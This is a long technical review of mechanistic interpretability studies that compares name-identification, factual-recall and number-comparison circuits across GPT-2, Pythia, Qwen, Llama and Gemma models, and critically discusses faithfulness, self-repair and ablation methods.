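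The S-inhibition heads pass on both which name is repeated and where it first occurred, but the location matters more. When Wang and colleagues altered the location information in the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads, this reduced the lead of "Mary" by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name but keeping its location had less than 8% of that effect. This part of the circuit therefore mainly signals the location of the name to ignore.

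Wang and colleagues suspected that the duplicate-token heads copy the location from GPT-2's position vectors, but they didn't test this. If they're right, the mechanism can't work the same way in Llama 3, Qwen2.5 or Gemma 2, which don't add position vectors to the residual stream. Those models could still use a pointer, but they would have to build it from other information.

### How much of the behaviour the circuit explains

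The usual measure of performance on this task is the logit difference, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small had an average difference of 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The right name scored higher in 99.3% of the sentences.

Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit alone. They replaced the output of all other heads with averages over the three-name sentences, and did the same for the circuit's heads at positions where those heads supposedly play no part. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance, a measure called faithfulness.

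A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. Suppose a model has two separate circuits and either can produce the answer alone. An explanation that covers only one would look complete. But if we remove that circuit from both the model and the explanation, only the model can still produce the answer. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from the full model and from their circuit, and checked whether the two still performed similarly.

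Wang and colleagues' circuit behaved much like the full GPT-2 small model when they removed the same random sets of heads, or whole classes of heads, from both. But it failed their hardest test, even in the model where they found it. When they searched for the sets whose removal would make the circuit and the model differ most, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes and usually had no obvious interpretation.

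Faithfulness also doesn't identify one correct circuit. A simpler version without the backup and negative heads differed from the full model by 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit. The explanation also barely covers the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues left running throughout. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones left GPT-2 small unable to do the task.

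### Prompts that repeat both names

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether the circuit explains GPT-2 small itself on two slightly different kinds of sentences. DoubleIO mentions Mary a second time. Its first sentence ends with "Mary was happy", and a new one starts at "John gave a drink to". TripleIO adds another sentence between them, "Mary sat on a bench."

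The three-step procedure should fail on both DoubleIO and TripleIO prompts. In DoubleIO, it eliminates both names. In TripleIO, "Mary" is the most repeated name, so a rule that suppresses repeated names should favour "John". Yet GPT-2 small preferred "Mary" in about 89% of the DoubleIO prompts. Wang and colleagues had tried similar prompts and found that the model chose the right name about 77% of the time, well below its usual 99.3%. Repeating "Mary" clearly lowers accuracy, but much less than the procedure predicts.

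The circuit alone did even better than the model:

| Measure | Original prompts | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, full model | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
| Logit difference, circuit alone | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
| Faithfulness (circuit ÷ model) | 0.895 | 1.285 | 2.586 |

A faithfulness of 2.586 is a bad result because a circuit should match the model's performance, not exceed it. Nainani and colleagues traced the excess to the way researchers isolate a circuit. In the original circuit, the heads that detect repetition act only at the second "John". The test replaces their output at every other position with an average, including at the second "Mary". Information about the repeated "Mary" therefore never reaches the S-inhibition heads, which still suppress "John". Because "John" is always the wrong answer in these prompts, the circuit nearly always answers correctly.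 Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking", after the label for the second mention of the subject.

The intact model behaves differently from the isolated circuit. For example, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the intact model, but attends mainly to "John" in the isolated circuit.

Nainani and colleagues also searched for new circuits on the changed prompts and found every head from the original circuit, plus extra connections from the added words. The connections overlapped with the original circuit's by 92% for DoubleIO and 85% for TripleIO. They conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well. That is fair as a claim about which heads GPT-2 small uses, but the short description of what those heads compute fails after a change of three words. A study that finds the same classes of heads in another model may therefore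 not have found the same algorithm. It could also repeat the S2 error if its ablations remove the information that would lead the circuit to a wrong answer.

### From GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium

Wang and colleagues did a preliminary study of GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, compared with 12 in GPT-2 small. As in the smaller model, only a few heads directly affected the logits, but not all of them attended to the two names. This suggested that the larger model does something more complicated.

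*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), a fuller study, found a closer match. It used path patching on 1,000 sentences and found that GPT-2 medium uses every type of component from the original circuit. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect the repeated name, inhibition heads pass this on, and mover heads copy the remaining name. The most important mover heads include 15.14, 16.15 and 18.5. Like the name movers in GPT-2 small, they come fairly late in the network, but the head numbers can't correspond because the models have different numbers of layers and heads.

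The negative heads behave differently in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. In GPT-2 small, they attend to all the names and reduce the right name's lead over the wrong one. In GPT-2 medium, the only active negative head, 19.1, attends just to the second "John" and lowers the score of "John", which helps the model choose the right name. Head 19.1 also had a larger direct effect on the logit difference than any other head. Going by the description of GPT-2 small, removing a negative head should improve the answer, but removing 19.1 from GPT-2 medium should make it worse.

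Merullo and colleagues also compared the name task with a task called Colored Objects. The prompt lists objects on a table, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to give the pencil's colour. GPT-2 medium's answer was always one of the three colours but was correct only 49.6% of the time. The two tasks shared 25 of their 32 most important heads.

The biggest difference was in the inhibition heads. They were active in the colour task too, but they spread their signal over all the colour words instead of concentrating on the wrong ones, so they didn't help the mover heads select the right one. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make this part of the circuit behave as it does in the name task. Accuracy on Colored Objects rose to 93.7%, and the mover heads changed as expected from the name circuit.

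This experiment is stronger evidence than a list of matching heads because it uses the explanation to predict the effect of a change. The change had nothing to repair in the name task, since GPT-2 medium already preferred the right name in every sentence. The experiment shows that the link between inhibition and mover heads serves more than one task in this model, but not whether the link exists outside the GPT-2 family.

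### Pythia models during training and at different sizes

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues looked for the circuit in Pythia, whose developers published 154 copies of each model from different points in training. They first repeated the analysis by hand in the fully trained Pythia 160M, then tested whether the same connections mattered earlier in training and in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

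They scored each connection by dividing the effect of ablating the heads they had classified by the effect of ablating all the heads that could influence that step. If ablating name movers and similar heads has an effect of 3 on the logits and ablating all the heads has an effect of 4, the score is 75%. The heads that write the answer scored above 70%. Scores for the earlier connections were generally above 50%, and none changed dramatically once the circuit had formed.

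These results are evidence that the broad algorithm transfers. Name movers, S-inhibition heads and some way of detecting repetition appeared at every size from 160M to 2.8B. But a score just above 50% means that nearly half of the effect at that step came from heads that don't fit any known class. The tests were also specific to the classes found in GPT-2, and the test for induction and duplicate-token heads required only an above-average score. A partly different algorithm could therefore have passed, though a completely different one would probably have produced low scores.

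Unlike GPT-2 small, Pythia 160M has no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, so it relies on induction heads to detect the repeated name. The larger Pythia models have both types. Pythia's copy-suppression heads also differ from their counterparts in GPT-2 small, the negative name movers, because they improve performance. When these heads act, both names already have high scores, and the heads lower the score of the repeated name, "John". The negative head in GPT-2 medium also lowers the score of "John", so GPT-2 small is the exception in this respect among the models compared.

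The individual heads were less stable than the algorithm. In Pythia 160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over its role, and performance held steady. The claim that head 4.6 is a name mover would have been true for only part of this training run.

Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with a correlation of 0.72 between model size and the number of components in the name circuit. Tigges and colleagues found that in larger models, more heads tend to share the same role, rather than each head having a more specialized one. They warn that their results come from one model family, with the same architecture and training setup at every size, and from tasks that small models can do. Harder tasks may allow more ways of reaching an answer.

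### Tests on Llama, Qwen and Gemma

*MIB* extends the name task to three newer families. It compares methods for finding circuits in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For a circuit C in a model N, it defines faithfulness as:

- f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here m is the difference in logits between the right answer to the prompt and the right answer to an altered version of it, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A circuit that matches the model has f = 1. The benchmark measures how far f is from 1 for circuits with between 0.1% and 100% of the model's connections, and combines the gaps into one number, where 0 is best.

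The table gives this number for random circuits and for two methods, exact patching and a gradient method. Exact patching tests every connection separately. The gradient method estimates the same effects from a few runs of the model, and Tigges and colleagues used a version of it in Pythia.

| Model | Accuracy on the name task | Random circuits | Exact patching | Gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
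| GPT-2 small | 92% | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99% | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 83% | 0.69 | too slow to run | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 0.74 | too slow to run | 0.01 |

The gradient method worked in all four models, so a limited set of connections can account for the behaviour in each. This is a modest form of transfer, though it wasn't guaranteed. The scores don't show whether the circuits contain name movers or S-inhibition heads. Another part of the benchmark tests whether particular heads carry particular information. Its baseline experiments on this task cover only GPT-2 small because they start from the heads that Wang and colleagues identified.

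Exact patching is a clearer case of failed transfer, since it was the best method in GPT-2 small but did badly in Qwen. *MIB* suggests that this may be because exact patching is slow and had to use fewer examples. Exact patching also tests each connection separately, so it can miss connections that matter only in combination.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a public competition that used the same benchmark. Three teams submitted eight methods, and the best improved on the earlier results, partly by combining several methods. The competition also compared ways of finding circuits and did not establish what the heads in them do.

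*MIB* scores each model's most likely next token, so a reasonable continuation such as "his" would count as wrong. Llama's 71% therefore doesn't mean that it confuses Mary with John in 29% of sentences. Even for GPT-2 small, accuracy varies with the scoring and the prompts. The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' sentences and reached 92% in *MIB*, but only 79.7% in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study of the model's errors.

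Venkatesh (2026) compared heads more directly in *Architecture, Not Scale*, removing them one after another from three Pythia and three Qwen2.5 models and counting how many it took to eliminate 80% of the logit difference.

| Model | Original logit difference | Layer of the most important head (total layers) | Ablations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.290 | 8 (12) | 5 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.408 | 12 (24) | 2 |
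| Pythia 6.9B | 0.546 | 16 (32) | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.389 | 23 (24) | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.368 | 0 (28) | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.791 | 0 (28) | 1 |

Venkatesh attributes the contrast to grouped-query attention, a design in which each head has its own queries but several heads share keys and values. In Pythia, as in GPT-2, every head has its own keys and values. On this account, sharing them concentrates Qwen's circuit in a single head, which would make large modern models easier to study than GPT-2 or Pythia.

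The counts aren't directly comparable, though. Venkatesh notes that ablating one shared set of keys and values disrupts every query head that uses it. Seven query heads share each set in Qwen2.5 0.5B and 7B, and six do in the 1.5B model, so one ablation in Qwen affects six or seven heads. In Pythia, two to five ablations affect only two to five heads. Qwen's circuit may therefore be no more concentrated than Pythia's when measured by the number of query heads.

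In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head is in the first layer. It can't be a name mover in the GPT-2 sense, because no earlier layer could have detected the repeated name. Ablating the attention heads in that layer also nearly eliminates these models' recall of facts, so the layer may do general processing that many tasks need, much as GPT-2's first MLP does. A control experiment that removed a random head from a middle layer did no damage, but that doesn't show whether the first layer's role is specific to names.

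After the ablation, Qwen2.5 1.5B preferred the wrong name, with a logit difference of −1.03. The ablation could have removed something like S-inhibition, but a damaged model that repeated recent words would make the same mistake, because "John" is the most recent and most frequent name in the sentence. Venkatesh didn't identify what the heads do, and acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. Isolating the effect of shared keys and values would require comparing two models that differ only in that respect.

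Venkatesh's low counts for Pythia are compatible with Tigges and colleagues' finding that larger models have larger circuits. Venkatesh counted how many heads must be removed before performance collapses, while Tigges and colleagues counted how many components are needed to maintain it. If three heads must act in sequence, removing any one breaks the circuit, so the count is one by the first method and three by the second.

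### The claim about GPT-Neo

The forum claim that GPT-Neo 125M does the name task "via composition of MLPs" would, if true, be the clearest example of two models of similar size using different mechanisms. No published study seems to have tested it yet. Wang, Merullo, Tigges, Venkatesh and their colleagues didn't include GPT-Neo, and neither did *MIB*.

The claim also can't be the whole explanation. An MLP processes each position separately, so no combination of MLPs can bring "Mary" from the start of the sentence to the final "to". At least one attention head has to move the name or some information about it. MLPs could still do much of the remaining computation, such as comparing the names or lowering the score of "John".

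The contrast with GPT-2 is also less sharp than it sounds, since GPT-2 small fails without its later MLPs too. Wang's and Merullo's teams patched connections between attention heads and let the MLPs recompute, so their method was bound to produce an explanation in terms of heads. A fair comparison would run the same experiments on both models, including path patching into and out of each MLP. The claim would have real support if patching the MLPs at the second "John" removed the lead "Mary" has in GPT-Neo but not in GPT-2 small.

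### Backup heads and dropout

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they removed all three name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had started to copy "Mary". Of the eight strongest backup heads, four closely resembled ordinary name movers even before the removal. Two attended equally to both names and copied both, and the other two favoured "John".

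They suggested that dropout caused the backup heads, because a model that keeps losing some of its internal values during training would benefit from spare heads that can fill in. If so, we shouldn't expect backup heads in most newer models, which are trained without dropout.

An early test used GPT-Neo, which was reportedly trained without dropout. In the forum experiment described earlier, heads 6.0, 6.6 and 6.11 improved the model's predictions only after head 6.1 was removed. The commenter who ran the experiment guessed that the model can use the three heads' outputs differently when 6.1 is missing, so that they compensate for its loss.

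The experiment is suggestive but small, and it didn't use the name task. Another commenter pointed out that a backup head may have a different main function and only happen to be useful when another head is missing. In that case, backup heads could arise without any training pressure towards robustness. The heads in GPT-2 that copied both names, or favoured "John", fit this idea fairly well.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind provide better evidence in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the company's Chinchilla family, trained without any form of dropout. They gave the model factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced a whole attention layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts. They averaged the results over 15 replacements because single replacements were noisy.

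They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the answer's logit. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and let all later layers respond. Suppose one layer adds 2 to the logit of "baseball" and a later layer adds 1. If ablating the earlier layer makes the later one add 2.5, the logit falls by only 0.5. The earlier layer's direct effect is therefore 2, but its total effect is 0.5.

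For most layers of the Chinchilla model, the total effect of removing the layer was smaller than its direct effect, and the two measures were only weakly correlated. We might expect the total effect to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused layer 20 to contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers barely changed. Late MLPs, which normally pushed the answer's score down, also compensated by doing so less when the attention layer's contribution was missing.

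This means compensation can occur without dropout. Dropout could still make it stronger, but comparing GPT-2 with Chinchilla can't show whether it does, because the models differ in many other ways. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers on factual prompts, so they didn't show that Chinchilla has backup name movers.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads in several model families and sizes, using ordinary training text instead of one narrow task. They found compensation, which they call self-repair, in every model. It was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes restoring more than the ablation had removed.

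One cause they identified is the final layer normalization, which can compensate without any spare heads. We can simplify normalization to dividing a vector by its length. Suppose the final vector is (4, 3), the score of "Mary" is the first coordinate after normalization, and one head contributed (2, 0). The vector's length is 5, so the score is 4/5 = 0.8. Without the head, the vector is (2, 3). If the length were still 5, the score would fall to 0.4. But the length is now about 3.6, so the score falls only to about 0.55. Normalization has made up for more than a third of the loss by rescaling what remains.

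The other cause is a small number of neurons that Rushing and Nanda say perform "Anti-Erasure". These neurons partly cancel what a head writes, and they cancel less when the head is removed. This resembles what McGrath and colleagues saw in Chinchilla's late MLPs. More speculatively, Rushing and Nanda connect self-repair with the idea that each layer refines the current prediction. On that view, if an earlier head fails to raise the score for "Mary", later layers have more to correct.

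Neither rescaling nor reduced cancellation depends on dropout, so compensation is likely to complicate ablation experiments in newer models too. Someone who looked for name movers by ablation alone could easily miss them. In GPT-2 small, removing all three name movers reduces the logit difference by only 5%, although path patching shows that they contribute more to the answer than any other heads. A weak ablation effect in Llama or Qwen is poor evidence that the model lacks the circuit, unless the researcher also measures each head's direct contribution and how the later layers respond to its removal.

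## Factual recall and number comparison across model families

GPT-2 small can find "Mary" by searching the prompt, but many answers depend on what a model learned in training. To complete "iPhone was developed by", a model must have stored the link between the iPhone and Apple in its weights. Early research on how models recall such facts mostly used the GPT family. Researchers also explained how GPT-2 small does a simple mathematical task, choosing a year later than a given one. Others have since tested both explanations in newer model families.

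### A remembered fact against a false statement

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied prompts that contradict a fact the model learned in training. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" from the first sentence or recall "Apple" from training. Across 10,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small ranked the true answer above the copied one only 4% of the time, and Pythia 6.9B did so 30% of the time.

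To find the heads responsible, Ortu and colleagues applied the logit lens to each head's output at the final position. They then compared the scores it gave the two answers:

- Δ = logit("Google") − logit("Apple")

A head with a positive Δ favours the false statement. In GPT-2 small, the strongest of these heads included 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the three name movers from the name task. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 supplied about 70% of all the support for the true answer.

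These two heads attend to "Google" in the first sentence and lower its score by an average of 1.13 and 1.05, respectively. They don't retrieve "Apple". They are also the negative name movers in the name task, and earlier research found that they suppress copying in GPT-2 small.

Ortu and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to "Google" by five. For example, if the heads normally lower the score for "Google" by 2 points, to 16, and "Apple" scores 14, the model answers "Google". With five times the attention, the heads lower the score for "Google" by about 10 points, to 8, and the model answers "Apple" even though the score for "Apple" hasn't risen. The share of true answers in GPT-2 small rose from 4% to 50%. In Pythia 6.9B, the same change to three heads (17.28, 20.18 and 21.8) raised it from 30% to 50%. These are best-case figures, because Ortu and colleagues tried four multipliers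 and kept the one that produced the most true answers.

The finding transfers at the level of the algorithm, since in both models a few heads in the later layers help the true answer by suppressing the false one. Pythia 6.9B is more than 50 times as large as GPT-2 small, and the two also differ in training text and in how they represent position. The experiment doesn't control for these differences, but that would matter more if the finding hadn't transferred, and here it held despite them. It reveals little about recall itself, because it explains how the models suppress "Google" but not how "Apple" got its score.

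### What the reproduction confirmed and what changed

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* repeated these experiments in 2025 and found a flaw in the data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that the model gets right when the prompt contains no false statement. But GPT-2 small's top prediction was right for only 5,179 of its 10,000 facts, and Pythia's for 9,137. The prompt creates no conflict when the model can't recall the fact.

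The reproduction confirmed the main results after rebuilding the datasets. In both models, attention layers contributed more to the outcome than MLPs, and a few specialized heads supported the true answer by suppressing the false one. Boosting the two heads in GPT-2 small raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%.

Ortu and colleagues also found that, in GPT-2's early layers, the true answer was most readable at the position of the subject, such as "iPhone". The reproduction didn't find this in Pythia, and it traced the GPT-2 result to the choice of topics. More than half of the GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or electronics, where the product's name often includes the company's, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". The lens can read "Honda" at that position even if the model has recalled nothing. For arts and entertainment, where a prompt might ask about a celebrity's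 citizenship, neither answer was strong at the subject's position.

The intervention's effect also depended on the topic. After the boost, true answers outnumbered false ones in only three categories: vehicles, electronics, and internet and telecoms. A claim about heads 10.7 and 11.10 based on car and computer brands therefore doesn't fully apply to other facts, even in GPT-2 small.

The prompt's wording also mattered. The boost raised the share of true answers from 2% to 31% when "Review" replaced "Redefine", and from 6% to 50% when "Validate" did. Turning the second sentence into a question had a larger effect. With no change to its heads, GPT-2 small gave the true answer 50% of the time when prompted with "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:". Much of the original preference for "Google" therefore came from the repeated sentence, which encourages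 the model to copy.

Boosting the heads on these questions raised the number of true answers from 2,158 to 2,751 out of 4,329 prompts, or from 50% to 64%. The share after boosting is 94% if we leave out the prompts that got some third answer, but those were nearly a third of all prompts. We should expect such answers if the heads only suppress, because making "Google" less likely doesn't guarantee that the model will answer "Apple".

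The reproduction also tested a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, which behaved similarly, giving the false answer 85% of the time. But only one head, 27.20, clearly favoured the false answer, and support for the true one was spread over many heads. Switching off 27.20 had only a mild effect, as did boosting the two heads that most favoured the true answer. The share of true answers rose from 15% to 22%.

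Llama may lack specialized heads, or the method may have missed them. The reproduction used logit lens readings to choose which heads to change, and in Llama the lens showed almost nothing in the first 15 layers. About half of each answer's final score appeared only in the last layer. The lens could miss an important head if that head writes in coordinates that the last layer converts. Patching each head's output and measuring the model's final answer would avoid this problem. Until someone does that, we don't know whether the algorithm transfers to Llama, only that the method doesn't.

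Size probably doesn't explain the difference, because Pythia 6.9B is nearly as large as Llama 3.1 8B. The two models do differ in training text, tokenizer and attention design.

### Shared keys and values

Let Q, K and V be the queries, keys and values, and d the length of a query. In the multi-head attention of GPT-2 and Pythia, head i computes:

- output_i = softmax(Q_i K_iᵀ / √d) V_i

In the grouped-query attention of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, r heads share the keys and values of one group g:

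- output_i = softmax(Q_i K_gᵀ / √d) V_g, where g is i / r, rounded down

In Qwen2.5 7B, each layer has 28 query heads and four sets of keys and values, so r is 7. Heads 0 to 6 use the first set, heads 7 to 13 the second, and so on. Developers chose this design to save memory. While generating text, a model keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and sharing each set among seven heads cuts that storage to a seventh.

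Venkatesh argues that this choice affects how concentrated a circuit is more than the number of parameters does. The evidence on recall comes from 493 prompts for simple facts with one-token answers, such as "The capital of France is". Venkatesh counted ablations as in the name task, but stopped when accuracy had dropped by 80%. One version of the test used the facts each model recalled correctly, and another used only facts that all three models in the family recalled correctly.

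| Model | Query heads in the model | Ablations needed, model's own facts | Ablations needed, shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 144 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 336 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 336 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 1 | 1 |

The contrast is large on shared facts. As in the name task, one ablation in Qwen disables six or seven query heads, but that is far fewer than 50 or 93.

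The results on each model's own facts are less favourable to Venkatesh's argument. Four ablations in Pythia 6.9B disable four heads, while one in Qwen2.5 7B disables seven. The number of ablations needed in Pythia also falls from 135 to 4 as the models grow, although their attention design stays the same, so either model size or the choice of facts matters a great deal. The shared facts are easier, since even the smallest Pythia model knows them. A fact that a model only just knows may be easier to disrupt, which would explain why Pythia 6.9B needed 4 ablations on its own facts and 93 on the shared ones.

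Venkatesh found a similar contrast for induction heads in tests with repeated random tokens. Pythia 1.4B needed 22 ablations and Pythia 6.9B needed 28, while the Qwen models needed two to six. But six ablations in Qwen2.5 7B can disable up to 42 query heads, so the contrast could disappear if we count query heads instead.

The prompts also differed, with the Pythia models completing sentences and the Qwen models answering questions. In the reproduction of Ortu and colleagues' work, the question format alone raised the share of true answers from GPT-2 small from 5% to 50%. Because training data and tokenizer differed as well, the difference in results cannot be attributed to attention design alone.

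Venkatesh also reports an abrupt change, which the paper calls a phase transition, between the 0.5B and 1.5B models of Qwen2.5. In the 0.5B model, the most important head for recall is in layer 4, and ablating all the heads in layer 0 reduces accuracy by 36%. In the 1.5B and 7B models, the most important head is in layer 0, and ablating all the heads in that layer reduces accuracy by 97% and 93%, respectively.

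Three models aren't enough to establish a threshold, though. Only one of them is below it, and that model also has fewer layers than the other two. The paper is also inconsistent about how many ablations are needed to break recall in the smallest model, giving eight in the text and one in the table. If eight is right, recall becomes more concentrated in the larger models, but if one is right, recall is already concentrated in the smallest model and only moves to an earlier layer in the larger ones.

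These experiments compare how many heads a task depends on in each model and where those heads are. They don't show what the heads compute. As in the name task, layer 0 may do general processing. Measuring how much the same ablation harms predictions on ordinary text would help settle this.

### Attention and MLPs in 17 models

Earlier studies of GPT models located factual recall mainly in the early MLPs, at the last token of the subject. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) checked whether this holds in 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They used 100 CounterFact prompts that each model completes correctly.

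Their main experiment adds random noise to the subject's embedding, so that the model can no longer tell what the sentence is about. It then restores the original output of one attention or MLP sub-block and measures how far the right answer recovers:

- indirect effect = P(answer, one output restored) − P(answer, noise only)

If the noise lowers the probability of "Apple" from 0.8 to 0.1 and restoring one MLP raises it to 0.4, that MLP has an indirect effect of 0.3.

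In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, the early MLPs had large effects at the subject's last token. In Qwen2.5 1.5B and a DeepSeek model made by further training a Qwen model, the early attention sub-blocks had large effects there.

A second experiment gave a different result. Choe and colleagues restored the residual stream but kept one kind of sub-block at its noisy value in the layers where its effects were most concentrated. If recall depends on those sub-blocks, most of the recovery should disappear.

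| Model | Recovery lost without attention | Recovery lost without MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | about 0% | 84% |

By this measure, all four models rely mainly on MLPs, and Qwen relies on attention less than GPT-2 XL does. Choe and colleagues think the test underestimates attention's role, because information blocked in one layer can still pass through other layers.

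They therefore tried a stronger intervention, setting the output of either attention or the MLPs to zero in five consecutive layers at the subject's last token. They counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were still related to the subject. Zeroing the early attention layers lowered this count substantially in Qwen, while zeroing the early MLPs did so in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B. Because they used zeros instead of averages, some of the drop may come from general damage to the model.

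The experiments suggest that early attention plays a larger part in Qwen than in most GPT and Llama models, but not that it replaces the MLPs. Choe and colleagues' results for the whole Qwen family show effects from both. Models within a family also differ. GPT-2 Large had strong effects in early attention, as did Llama 3.2 3B when Choe and colleagues blocked whole sub-blocks. Someone who had studied only GPT-2 Large would have described the GPT family differently.

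Like Qwen, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B use grouped-query attention, in which groups of heads share keys and values, but their factual recall resembles that of GPT-2 XL. Grouped-query attention therefore can't be the only reason recall depends on early attention in Qwen. It could still reduce the number of heads involved, which is what Venkatesh measured.

Choe and colleagues checked whether MLP width, the number of heads or vocabulary size could explain the pattern instead, but none of these separated the Qwen models from the rest. The pattern also remained when every subject was a single token, so it doesn't come from how the tokenizer splits names.

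The DeepSeek models are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its reasoning model, R1. They mostly kept the pattern of the model they came from, with a strong role for early MLPs in the Llama version and for early attention in most of the Qwen versions, though the 7B Qwen version gave inconsistent results. The difference between the Qwen and Llama models therefore probably arises before this later training, either from the original training data and method or from some combination of design choices. Because the DeepSeek models so often resemble the models they came from, the 17 models provide fewer than 17 independent cases.

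The comparison tests the algorithm only coarsely, by checking which type of sub-block adds facts to the subject's representation. At this level, the GPT-2 account holds for most of the Llama models but only partly for Qwen.

### The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small

Number comparison is a cleaner task than recall because the right answers follow from a rule. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". GPT-2's tokenizer splits 1732 into "17" and "32", so the next token should be a two-digit number above 32. If YY is the start year's last two digits and p_y is the probability of the ending y, their measure is:

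- probability difference = sum of p_y for y > YY − sum of p_y for y ≤ YY

A model that put 90% of its probability on later years and 10% on the others would score 80%. GPT-2 small scored 81.7%.

Hanna and colleagues found the circuit with path patching, the method used for the name task. They swapped in outputs from a copy of each sentence in which the start year ended in 01. Almost any two-digit ending is valid after 1701, so a part of the model that had been ruling out early years should stop doing so.

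The circuit's seven attention heads, in layers 5 to 9, attend to "32" and copy it to the final position. The MLPs in layers 8 to 11 then raise the scores of the later years. The MLP in layer 8 affects the scores mostly through its input to the later MLPs, while those in layers 9 and 10 raise exactly the years above 32. The MLP in layer 11 mainly raises the first 50 or so years after the start, which is consistent with few wars lasting longer.

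Several neurons have to combine to do the comparison. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern of scores, which a stronger activation only scales up, but the correct pattern changes with the start year. For example, one neuron could raise the scores of all years above 40, and another the scores of all years above 60. Both could be active when the start year is 65, but only the first when it is 45. Hanna and colleagues found that the ten most important neurons in layer 10 together produced a rough version of greater-than.

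GPT-2 small kept 89.5% of its performance when only the circuit received the real start year and the rest of the model received 01. When the circuit received 01 and the rest of the model received the real start year, the score fell to −36.6%, so the model assigned more probability to years that were too early.

The circuit also worked on some other prompts. On sentences of the form "started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17", it recovered 98.8% of the model's performance, and on a range of prices 88.9%. On a rising list of years it recovered only 67.8%, until Hanna and colleagues added two heads and another MLP. But GPT-2 small also used the circuit for "ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", where the answer should be below 32, and its answers were too high. For "1732 is smaller than 17", where the circuit would have helped, the model used other components and repeated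 32. The circuit therefore doesn't give the model a general ability to compare numbers.

*What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compares GPT-2 small with DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate it. The study lists six heads for number comparison, but only the two in the earliest layers exist in DistilGPT-2, which has no layers 9 to 11. The smaller model still retained 87.7% of GPT-2 small's performance, even though most of the named components, including the last three MLPs in Hanna and colleagues' circuit, have no counterpart in the same layers. The remaining layers may carry out the same two stages, but the performance figure alone can't show that. Because DistilGPT-2 learned from GPT-2's outputs, the result is also weak evidence about models trained independently.

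### Comparing two numbers in Qwen, Llama and Gemma

*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) looked for a shared circuit for comparing numbers in six newer models. It used prompts such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:" and compared the models' scores for "Yes" and "No". All six models could do the task, answering correctly at least 98% of the time.

To find the important heads, they swapped the two numbers, which reverses the answer. They then patched each head's output at the final position from the "Yes" prompt into the "No" prompt. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the preference for "Yes".

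| Model | Most important head | Its score | Score of the next head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 17.1 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 24.5 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3 4B | 22.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.15 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
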